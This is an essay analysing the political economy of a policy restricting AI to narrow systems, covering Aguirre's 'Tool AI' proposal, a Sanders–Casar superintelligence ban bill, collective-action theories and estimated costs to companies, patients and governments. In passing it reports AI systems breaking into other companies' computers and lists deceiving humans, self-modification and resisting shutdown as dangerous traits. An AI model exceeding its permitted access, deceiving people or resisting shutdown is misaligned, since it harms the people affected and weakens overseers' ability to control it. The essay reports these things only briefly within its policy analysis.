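# Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits in the politics of restricting general AI

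## What a narrow-only AI policy would restrict

A narrow-only AI policy permits artificial intelligence (AI) systems built for particular tasks and forbids or caps highly capable general ones. Its supporters fear that if companies keep improving general systems, those systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They think task-specific systems carry much less of that danger and could still deliver most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines. The idea remains a proposal, and the bill closest to it reached the United States Congress in September 2026.

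Under a narrow-only AI policy, a few companies and their investors would lose a business in which they have invested enormous sums. Everyone, including those companies, would gain a lower chance of disaster, but nobody would see that benefit arrive. Theories of collective action, which explain when people with a shared interest act on it together, predict that the companies will organise and most of the public will not. Testing that prediction requires specifying what the policy would forbid, because that determines who would lose.

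### Narrow and general systems

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks, and does nothing else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, and have to retrain before it can take on a new one. Narrow AI can still be powerful. Programs of this kind already play chess and Go better than any human.

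Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a general system that writes software, works on mathematical problems and answers questions about medicine. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI loosely means AI that is about as able as a human across most mental work, and superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond that.

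A narrow-only policy would restrict general systems but allow powerful narrow ones, for two reasons. First, general systems are harder to predict. AI systems learn how to reach a goal without anyone telling them how, so their makers cannot reliably foresee what they will do. With a protein predictor, that uncertainty is limited to one task and an inspector knows roughly what to test, but with a general system it extends to every task the system can attempt, including ones its makers never considered. Second, Aguirre argues that humans are so effective because they combine breadth with competence and independence, and that software with the same combination could take over whole jobs and eventually whole institutions.

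Generality is only a rough proxy for danger. A narrow system for designing viruses could do far more harm than a general assistant of modest ability. An engineer can also combine many narrow tools into something that behaves like a general system. A narrow-only rule would have to address such combinations, which simply banning "general AI" does not do.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and executive director of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to close what he calls the gates to AGI and superintelligence. He objects to systems that match or exceed the best humans in autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) all at once. He thinks a system that lacks one of these can be governed the way other powerful technologies are.

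He would have developers build "Tool AI" instead of AGI, meaning systems that may be extremely capable but stay under human control because they avoid the triple combination. He expects these tools to speed up medicine, science and education, and he allows developers to combine them into larger systems as long as people keep oversight.

He proposes four measures to enforce this limit. Two of them work through "compute", the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.

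Companies would first have to measure and report their compute in a standard way. Governments would then set hard caps on compute for training and operation, so that no system becomes too powerful or runs too fast. Both the law and security features inside the specialised chips would enforce the caps. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make those chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch.

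The next measure is strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. These developers would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would have safe harbours from that liability. The last measure is tiered regulation. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to give extensive safety guarantees before development and again before deployment, while weaker or more specialised systems would get proportionately lighter oversight.

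A strict narrow-only rule would go further than Aguirre's scheme. Consider an assistant that can discuss any subject expertly but acts only when a person tells it to. It is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. A narrow-only rule would forbid it once it became capable enough, whereas Aguirre's scheme could allow it, subject to the compute caps and safety tiers. His ban on systems with all three traits is also conditional. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, states that they must not be built "until we can guarantee they are secure", and Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day choose to build them, if it decides deliberately and as a whole. Much then depends on who judges whether the guarantee is good enough.

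A compute cap could be stricter than a narrow-only rule in one respect. It applies regardless of a system's purpose, because chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether the system is learning protein shapes or English. A cap could therefore stop a very large narrow system that a narrow-only rule would allow, though it could also miss a general system trained efficiently enough to stay under the limit.

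The policy's looseness is politically useful because it would lower the cost to AI companies, which are the most likely to fight it. They could still sell a broad class of products, and the safe harbours would give them a commercial reason to prefer controllable designs.

How much they would still lose depends on whether tools can deliver the benefits people expect from general AI. The whole argument rests on the factual claim that they can, which Aguirre asserts and opponents of restriction doubt. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argued in a 2026 ITIF statement that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. If narrow tools could do nearly all of that, Castro's objection would be reduced to the companies' own losses. If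 they could not, patients and consumers would lose too.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. To make their case in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they cite acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had broken into other companies' computers. All three companies had earlier promised to halt or pause development if the technology outran their safeguards, but in the sponsors' view none had acted on the promise.

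The central ban covers developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed the definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with the announcement, described a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide range of fields or tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced bill in much the same way.

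The earlier wording would cover an AI that only matched people across many fields, but the later wording would not. If Brockman was right about Astra, the earlier wording might have outlawed a product that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement.

Both versions have a second branch, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This branch doesn't depend on breadth, so a narrow system could in principle meet it.

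Another provision could also restrict some narrow systems. Casar pointed reporters to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. Which reading is correct would matter to makers of biological design tools, since an outright ban might cover a tool that does only biology.

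The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. According to Stan's account of the section-by-section summary, that term covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold depends on the amount of computation used in training, regardless of what the system is for. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of legislation, describes an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, with a threshold above 10^26, ten times as high. That bill also includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, which brings it closer to Aguirre's combination of traits.

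Neither the press release nor the summary of 3 September lists an exemption for narrow systems, although documents that short could easily omit one. Casar did say the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The threshold would mostly determine which systems are paused. AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train, so a system like it would escape the pause, while a much larger scientific model might need an explicit exemption.

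The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would monitor the most advanced systems for as long as they exist, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban.

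Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

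The permanent ban is more lenient than a strict narrow-only rule, because a general system at or below human level could be legal if it had a charter and approval. The pause is harsher, because while it lasted nobody could develop any system above the threshold, whatever its purpose.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. When it appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in November. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that Democrats did win both, and that the two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after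 the vote. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them unless both chambers act before early January 2027. Landes expects obstacles even with Democratic majorities: the definition of superintelligence has to survive court challenges, Democrats may split over 20-year sentences, and the Senate's procedures give opponents ways to block a bill. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, could also veto it.

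### Who would bear the cost and who would share the benefit

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with clean air over a city. Safety from an AI catastrophe would be a global public good. If a ban worked, it would protect people who had never heard of it and executives who had fought it as fully as those who had spent years campaigning for it.

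That tempts people to free ride, which means enjoying the shared benefit while leaving the work of securing it to others. Even an unselfish person who worries a good deal about AI may reason that one more letter to a senator will take an evening to write and change nothing. If most people reason this way, few letters arrive, and the senator concludes that voters do not care.

A ban on general AI would impose a concentrated cost on its developers, meaning a loss that falls heavily on a few identifiable people or organisations. Each developer can estimate how much it would lose and treat lobbying as an ordinary business expense. The lower chance of catastrophe is a diffuse benefit, spread over so many people that none of them has much reason to fund a campaign for it. Many of them have not been born yet, so they cannot vote or donate.

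The benefit of a restriction is a reduction in a risk whose size is disputed, so people who think the danger negligible see no gain. A ban in one country might also add little safety if developers elsewhere carried on. The contrast between concentrated costs and diffuse benefits is also only partly accurate. Millions of households would share the loss of the cheaper goods that ITIF describes. Aguirre contends that AI companies are after the money that employers now spend on human labour. If he is right, workers in the most exposed occupations have their own wages to protect, and some of them already have unions.

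| Group | What a narrow-only policy would mean for it | How the stake is spread |
|---|---|---|
| Companies building general AI, and their investors | Loss of future products and of returns on past spending | Highly concentrated |
| Governments that want growth or a technological lead | Loss of expected growth and advantage | Concentrated in a few states |
| Some patients | Later treatments, where narrow tools cannot replace general AI | Heavy for each, though few can know in advance that they are affected |
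| Consumers | Loss of some cheaper goods and services | Diffuse |
| Workers whose jobs general AI could do | Protection of wages and employment | Concentrated by occupation |
| Makers of narrow AI | More customers and capital | Concentrated |
| Everyone now alive | A lower chance of catastrophe | Diffuse |
| People not yet born | A better chance of existing and of living safely | Diffuse, with no means of acting |

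Faced with these stakes, who would organise?

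## Theories of why small groups defeat large ones, and when they do not

The standard answer comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want, because each of them has a reason to free ride. Political scientists had long assumed that such people would act together, much as one person pursues a private aim.

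### When one member will pay for everyone

Take a benefit that goes to a whole group once anybody secures it, such as a tax rebate or the defeat of a bill. Let V be its total value to the group, F the fraction of that value that reaches one particular member, and C the cost of securing it. The member's own gain is F × V. Paying the full cost alone leaves the member better off by F × V − C, which is positive only if F × V is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V gives Olson's condition:

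F > C / V

A member who would receive 20% of a group's gain from a campaign will pay for the whole campaign if it costs less than that share.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each, and a campaign to defeat it would cost $10 million. The companies have $100 million at stake in total, so the campaign's cost as a fraction of that total, C / V, is 0.1. Each company's share of the total, F, is 0.2. Because F is larger than C / V, any one company could pay for the campaign alone and still come out $10 million ahead.

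Now suppose the same rule would give a million citizens $1,000 each, and a campaign to pass it also costs $10 million. Together they would gain $1 billion, ten times what the companies would lose. The campaign would cost only 1% of the total gain (C / V = 0.01), but each citizen's share of that gain, F, is one in a million. A single citizen who paid for the whole campaign would spend $10 million to get $1,000.

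The citizens could instead chip in $10 each, far less than the $1,000 each would gain if the campaign succeeded. But if one of them keeps her $10, the campaign is still 99.9999% funded, and she still gets her $1,000 if it succeeds. If the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, her $10 adds one in a million to her chance of getting $1,000, which is worth a tenth of a cent. If everyone reasons this way, a rule worth $1 billion to the public fails because five companies would lose $100 million.

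A member who does pay will usually buy too little. Olson showed that a lone payer stops spending when its own share of the extra gain equals the extra cost, whereas the group would do best to continue until the whole extra gain equals the extra cost. If another $5 million of advertising would save five companies a total of $15 million, each would get only $3 million, so none would buy it alone. The burden also tends to fall on whoever has the most at stake. If one company accounted for half the industry's potential loss, it might pay for everything while its smaller rivals paid nothing.

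### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even after paying the full cost alone. The five companies are an example. Such a group can still fail if each member waits for another to pay, though Olson doubts that the members would all keep making that mistake.

In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking. If the companies' campaign cost $40 million and saved each of them $20 million, no company would fund it alone. Splitting the bill would cost each company $8 million, and each would know whether the others had paid. They might or might not reach a deal.

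A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. The million citizens are a latent group. To organise them, somebody has to offer a selective incentive, which is a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes.

Olson concluded that farmers joined the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby, for its services and that its political strength was a by-product. Its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, while it was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Membership later passed 1.5 million as its affiliated businesses expanded and offered benefits, including insurance, that normally went only to members. The Farm Bureau seems to have grown fastest when its policies were least popular, judging by polls and elections.

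Companies can usually organise without such help because most industries contain few firms. Of the 421 American metal-products trade associations he cites, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Even fewer companies are building the most capable general AI, and they already employ lawyers and lobbyists.

But small groups' advantage shrinks as an issue comes to matter to more people. Olson thought single industries were powerful on questions that mattered mainly to them, such as tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole was another latent group. Its big national organisations had failed to stop welfare legislation and progressive taxation. On questions that divided the nation, they faced unions and other large groups that had already organised. AI developers should therefore do better in a quiet negotiation over how to measure computing power than in an election over whether to ban superintelligence.

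### Does it matter that the stake is survival?

Each of the million citizens had only $1,000 at stake, while supporters of a narrow-only policy think everyone's life is at stake. A purely selfish person would still keep their money. Suppose a woman values her own life at $10 million and believes that a fully funded $10 million campaign would cut her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $500,000 to her. A $10 donation from her would pay for a millionth of the campaign, so it would buy her about 50 cents' worth of safety.

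The result changes if she cares about other people. If she values the lives of twenty friends and relatives as much as her own, her $10 buys safety worth $10.50 to her. If she thinks even a fully funded campaign has a one in ten chance of success, she would have to care this much about 200 people, including herself, to break even. Many people care at least a little about far more than 200 others, and some care about people not yet born. Safety from catastrophe can therefore attract donations that a tax rebate would not, if donors believe the danger is real and the campaign could reduce it.

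Olson noted in a footnote that if people expect an infinite benefit from a utopian movement, even a minute share of it could justify a contribution, and a very large group could behave like a privileged one. He doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements, and he thought his theory offered little insight into philanthropic lobbies. This limits what the theory can predict about the campaign against general AI, since many of its supporters say they are acting for everyone.

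A large group is also more likely to contain somebody who is unusually rich or committed. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver made this point against Olson in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). A wealthy donor who cares enough can pay for a campaign that a million ordinary citizens would not. Early contributions can also make later ones more effective, for instance by paying for an office and staff who recruit others.

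Citizens can vote, too. Olson thought voting takes so little effort that many people disregard it, so somebody who would never give money to a party may still vote for it. He accepted that politicians seeking votes sometimes serve people who have no lobby. But this works only if voters know what their representatives did. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued in 2003 that people judge politicians mainly on the issues that affect them most, because those are the ones they follow. She cited American sugar quotas, which preserved 2,261 jobs at a cost to the country of more than $500,000 per job. Sugar workers knew who had protected them, but few shoppers knew what the quotas cost them. An employee at an AI company will probably know how her senator voted on a cap on computing power, but most of her neighbours will not.

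### Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

Olson explained who organises. Three economists at the University of Chicago then asked what governments do with the pressure.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as something industries try to obtain. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to raise its profits. He listed four favours that industries seek: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over substitutes for their products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often better than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

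Stigler's study of trucks is closer to the AI case. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks in the 1920s and 1930s, and responded in part by promoting state regulation. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler found that states set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and the average rail journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

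Makers of narrow AI could use a narrow-only policy in the same way, since it would remove a substitute for their products. Companies building general AI would get no such benefit from a ban, though they might benefit from a licence that they could afford and a start-up could not. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor who opposes most AI-specific laws, draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape any such law. His warning applies more to charters and approvals than to an outright ban, because a ban leaves no licence to profit from. It could still apply to the drafting of a ban's exemptions.

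Stigler thought that laws rarely hurt the industries they regulate, and he cited heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as exceptions. If he was right, a narrow-only policy would be a rare kind of law. But a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the Chicago research centre named after him, concedes that he overstated his case.

Sam Peltzman gave the politician a more active role in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His politician wants votes and can win them both by raising an industry's profits and by lowering its customers' prices. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a slightly lower price costs the company almost nothing and pleases all its customers. The politician will therefore push the price down at least a little. If the price is fully competitive, a slight increase only mildly annoys customers but pleases the company a great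 deal. The price that wins the most votes lies between these two, so even a powerful industry rarely gets everything it wants.

Applied to AI, Peltzman's reasoning suggests that politicians would probably compromise on a rule well short of a ban on general AI. If developers are unregulated, a mild rule such as compulsory reporting costs them little and reassures worried voters. If general AI is banned, relaxing the ban slightly would be worth a great deal to developers. Compromise may work less well for safety than for prices. Half a price cut gives customers half the saving, but if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, a half-measure could satisfy voters while removing much less than half the danger.

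Peltzman later stressed that beneficial rules can also protect large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of his examples. America's testing requirements for new drugs are expensive, and established firms can afford them far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 made banking safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. An AI safety rule could likewise do some good while strengthening the largest developers.

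Becker (1983), *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, models opposing groups as direct competitors. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group turns its resources into pressure, how many people each contains, and how much the policy wastes. Economists call this waste "deadweight cost", a loss to one group that nobody gains. If a subsidy costs taxpayers $2 for every $1 its recipients receive, taxpayers have more reason to fight it than recipients have to defend it. As the waste rises, taxpayers push harder and recipients ease off, so wasteful policies face more resistance than efficient ones, even when their beneficiaries are well organised.

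This matters more for a narrow-only policy than anything in Stigler or Peltzman, because it can favor either side. The worse narrow tools are as substitutes for general AI, the more a ban wastes and the harder its opponents will fight. But if general AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe, leaving it unrestricted is the wasteful policy. The expected loss to everyone could be far larger than the developers' profits, so the public would have more to fight for. Which policy is wasteful depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates of that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

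Becker's mechanism also works only on losses that people perceive, and a small change in the chance of catastrophe has no visible effect on anyone's finances. Even if people did perceive it, the public would still have Olson's problem.

His theory suggests how supporters could weaken the opposition. Every valuable use of AI that a rule needlessly forbids gives somebody a reason to oppose the rule. A clear exemption for tools such as AlphaFold would barely reduce safety and would leave medical researchers with less to oppose. Aguirre's safe harbours would have a similar effect, while a threshold that covered large scientific models would strengthen the opposition.

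### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that industries capture regulation as regularly as Stigler thought. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, he sent students to study how government agencies worked in the late 1970s and set out his own theory in the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by who loses and who gains. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a handout on a Stanford University website.

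| | Widely spread benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely spread costs** | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) | Client politics (river and harbour projects) |
| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) | Interest-group politics (telecommunications rules) |

Stigler's industries fall in the "client" cell, where a small group gains at everyone else's expense and hardly anyone objects. A narrow-only policy belongs in the "entrepreneurial" cell, because a few companies would bear the costs of a benefit to everyone. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful force in America between 1966 and 1994, although Olson's theory on its own implies that such laws should almost never pass.

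Wilson thought such laws need somebody to take on the work of organising the public. This policy entrepreneur may be a senator, a campaigner or a journalist, and may want votes, fame or a safer world. The usual example is Ralph Nader, whose campaign for safer cars preceded a federal law in 1966. Sanders and the Future of Life Institute are trying to do the same for AI. In an appendix he added in 1971, Olson accepted that entrepreneurs matter but doubted that they could hold a large group together without selective incentives. However, a group campaigning for only one law may not need to stay together for long.

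The entrepreneur also needs a crisis or scandal. People who normally ignore a subject will take an interest in it for a few weeks after a disaster, so they are much easier to reach. Campaigners against superintelligence can't wait for the disaster they warn about, because it might leave nobody able to legislate. They have to rely on lesser incidents, such as the break-ins that Sanders and Casar cite, and persuade people that these foreshadow something worse.

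Finally, the cause has to be hard to attack in public. In 1986 a law on removing asbestos from schools passed Congress without an opposing vote, and a conservative president signed it. Conlan, Beam and Posner (2002), in *Four Pathways of Power*, note that the supporting science was incomplete and that the law imposed costs on schools. But few politicians want to defend leaving asbestos near children. "Preventing human extinction" is at least as hard to oppose. Twenty-year prison sentences for developers and the prospect of losing a technological race are much easier to attack, so opponents will probably say they share the goal and object to the means.

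Wilson's types depend on how people perceive costs and benefits, so both sides can try to change which type a policy falls into. ITIF presents the costs as widely spread when it warns of higher prices and delayed cures. If voters accept that, the contest becomes majoritarian and the companies look like defenders of ordinary consumers. A union can instead tell its members that the policy would save their jobs. That makes the benefits look concentrated and turns the dispute into interest-group politics, with organised groups on both sides.

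Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson classified policy changes by how each spreads costs and benefits. Passing a ban on general AI would be entrepreneurial politics, but repealing one would be client politics, because a few companies would gain a great deal while everyone else bore a slightly higher risk. Supporters could win a ban during a crisis and then lose it clause by clause in quieter years. A permanent agency or an international treaty would make this gradual repeal harder.

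The typology indicates what kind of conflict to expect but does not reliably predict who wins, a limit that *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* acknowledges.

### Unlikely allies and threatened assets

So far the public has had to face the companies more or less alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how a diffuse group can gain an ally with a concentrated interest. Laws in parts of the American South closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, had a concentrated financial interest in keeping the laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

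In the AI case, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists. The bootleggers could be makers of narrow AI, or workers who want to keep their wages. Such allies bring the money and organisation that a latent group lacks, but they care about the law's details as well as its purpose. A bootlegger wants the liquor shops to close but does not want more police looking for illegal liquor. Similarly, a company selling software for designing proteins might welcome a ban on general systems but oppose a clause on biological weapons that covered its own product. Restriction has a better chance under Yandle's theory than under Olson's, but the resulting law may protect profits better than it protects lives.

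Opponents of a ban can form the same kind of alliance. A patients' group that sincerely wants faster cures can make the public case against the ban while AI companies pay for the advertising.

Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), went further and argued that being small and well organised can be a handicap. Retirees, patients and consumers have often won representation despite being diffuse groups. People suspect that a company asking for a law wants money, but they are readier to believe that a diffuse group that mobilises speaks for the public. Trumbull calls this advantage a "legitimacy premium". Companies therefore look for partners among activists and officials, forming "legitimacy coalitions" that shape policy. If he is right, an AI company's money buys less influence than Olson's theory implies, and the company will spend much of it on finding sympathetic people to make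 its case. But the premium goes only to diffuse groups that have already mobilised, so it does not explain how they get started.

Climate politics poses a different challenge. Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), argue that scholars have concentrated too much on free riding between states and too little on who owns what. Climate policy would destroy the value of some assets, such as coal mines and oil fields, while climate change threatens others, such as coastal property. Owners on both sides could lose their livelihoods, so both have strong reasons to organise. Their political power also changes with the value of their assets.

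People on both sides of the dispute over general AI have assets at stake. A policy that allowed only narrow AI would reduce the value of AI companies' shares and of the data centres they built to train general systems. It would protect the skills of translators, which are their main asset even though they cannot sell them, and the businesses of companies that make specialised software. Either side could grow stronger over time. Each new data centre gives more investors and local governments a reason to oppose a ban, while more workers have a reason to want one as general AI starts to replace their occupations. But workers who have already lost their jobs may have less money and a weaker union to fight with.

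The comparison with climate change does not hold for catastrophe itself. Rising seas ruin beach houses but leave oil fields intact, so their owners have opposed interests. An AI catastrophe could destroy both translators and data centres. Colgan, Green and Hale's theory can explain a fight over wages and investments, but the safety a ban is meant to provide is still a global public good.

### Predictions

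Researchers could test these theories by looking at where each side's money comes from, what AI companies ask for, when laws advance and who joins the campaigns. The defeat of a bill like Sanders' would be weaker evidence and would not by itself prove Olson right, because most bills fail and well-informed voters might reject a ban they thought would do more harm than good. Finding that AI companies outspend their opponents would also settle little, since nearly all these theories allow for that.

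| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | A few companies pay for most of the opposition; supporters depend on a few large donors or on groups that already exist for other reasons | Many small donors sustain a large new organisation that offers them nothing in return |
| Stigler | Leading developers accept costly licences that deter newcomers, and fight bans | They resist licences as hard as bans |
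| Peltzman | Legislatures adopt partial limits, and tighten them as public worry grows | They swing between a near-total ban and no rules at all |
| Becker | Exemptions for valuable narrow tools weaken the opposition | The same groups fight just as hard after winning exemptions |
| Wilson | Restrictions advance in bursts, after incidents and behind a prominent sponsor | Serious incidents and able sponsors leave the law unchanged |
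| Yandle | Businesses or unions that would profit join the campaign and shape the details | Restrictions pass without any such allies |
| Trumbull | AI companies recruit patients, consumers or small businesses to argue for them | Companies lobby openly in their own name and win as often |
| Colgan, Green and Hale | Support follows people's exposure to lost income more closely than their fear of catastrophe | Fear of catastrophe predicts who joins and donates, whatever their occupation |

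## Economic estimates of who would pay and who would gain

Each of these theories uses what people stand to lose or gain to predict who will organise. Economists can roughly estimate the value of the safety benefits because they have standard ways of valuing a lower risk of death. The cost of a ban is harder to estimate because it depends on how much general AI would have earned and how much of that narrow tools could replace, and both are guesses.

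### Companies, investors and pensions

Annual revenue is a poor measure of what an AI company would lose from a ban. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of general AI a year and spends $45 billion providing it. A ban would end the sales and most of the spending, so the owners would lose about $5 billion a year in profit. Their wealth could fall by far more. If investors value the company at $1 trillion because they expect much higher profits later, most of that value would disappear once a ban looked certain.

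The loss also depends on what else a company sells. OpenAI earns nearly all its money from general models, so a strict ban could destroy it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, would keep AlphaFold and its large advertising business.

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. If general AI were banned halfway through such a plan, the companies could cancel the remaining spending. The finished buildings and their chips could run narrow models, or other companies' websites and databases, but many owners would be trying to sell the same capacity at once. Narrow models would be slow to use up that capacity, because systems like AlphaFold need little computing. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips and in October 2025 became the first company worth $5 trillion, would lose sales because narrow models need so little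 computing. A cap on computing power would hurt Nvidia more than a rule about generality alone, which would let makers of narrow AI buy as many chips as they liked.

Ordinary savers would bear some of the losses from a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are among the largest holdings of any fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, and many pensions hold such funds. Suppose a nurse has $200,000 in one, with 30% of it in companies whose shares would fall by 40% after a ban. She would lose $24,000, or 12%. Most of the loss would fall on richer people, since the wealthiest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

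The nurse might also gain from the ban if general AI threatened her wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) treats AI shares as partial insurance against that threat. Chen, an economist at America's Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents produced nearly everything else. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they consume 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple at the same time, so their shares pay out just when households need the money. If the advance has a 1% chance of happening each period, this insurance value makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends.

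The insurance is incomplete because founders and early investors hold stakes that ordinary savers cannot buy. According to the paper, households might therefore want to block AI even when it would make society richer overall. Chen warns in the preface that this result is correct only if the model leaves out extinction. The result could help explain why someone whose pension is heavily invested in AI shares would still support a ban to protect her wages, but it can't be used to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept. It also suggests that, if general AI produced enormous wealth, a government could compensate the losers instead of banning it, even through a very wasteful system of payments.

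### Patients

Some of AI's medical benefits already come from narrow tools. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) mentions protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model to predict which molecules would stop bacteria from growing. It picked out halicin, which killed several drug-resistant species in laboratory tests. Patients waiting for a new antibiotic or an earlier cancer diagnosis would lose little under a rule that exempted such tools.

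The larger hope is that general systems will do the research themselves, from reading the literature to proposing a cause for a disease and designing an experiment to test it. Jones considers a case in which AI cures cancer and heart disease and so halves the death rate, which in his simplified model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Patients whose diseases nobody understands would have the most to lose from a ban, because someone has to specify what a narrow tool should look for.

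General AI would not remove every delay in drug development, because a trial still has to run long enough to find out whether patients get better. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Choosing better candidates could raise the success rate, but narrow tools could do some of that too.

### Governments

Transformative AI means AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that economies would grow by about 1.75% a year without it and perhaps by 20% to 30% with it. They add that narrow AI could raise productivity enough to offset some of the drag from ageing populations. A government that allowed only narrow AI might therefore keep roughly ordinary growth but give up the chance of much faster growth.

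Even much slower growth than they expect would greatly increase tax revenue. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts American output at about $85,000 per person. After ten years, it would be about $104,000 with 2% annual growth and $220,000 with 10%. American governments at all levels collect roughly a quarter of output in tax. At that rate, they would collect about $26,000 per person with 2% growth and $55,000 with 10%, a difference of about $10 trillion a year for 340 million people. If general AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, they would still collect about $900 billion more in the tenth year.

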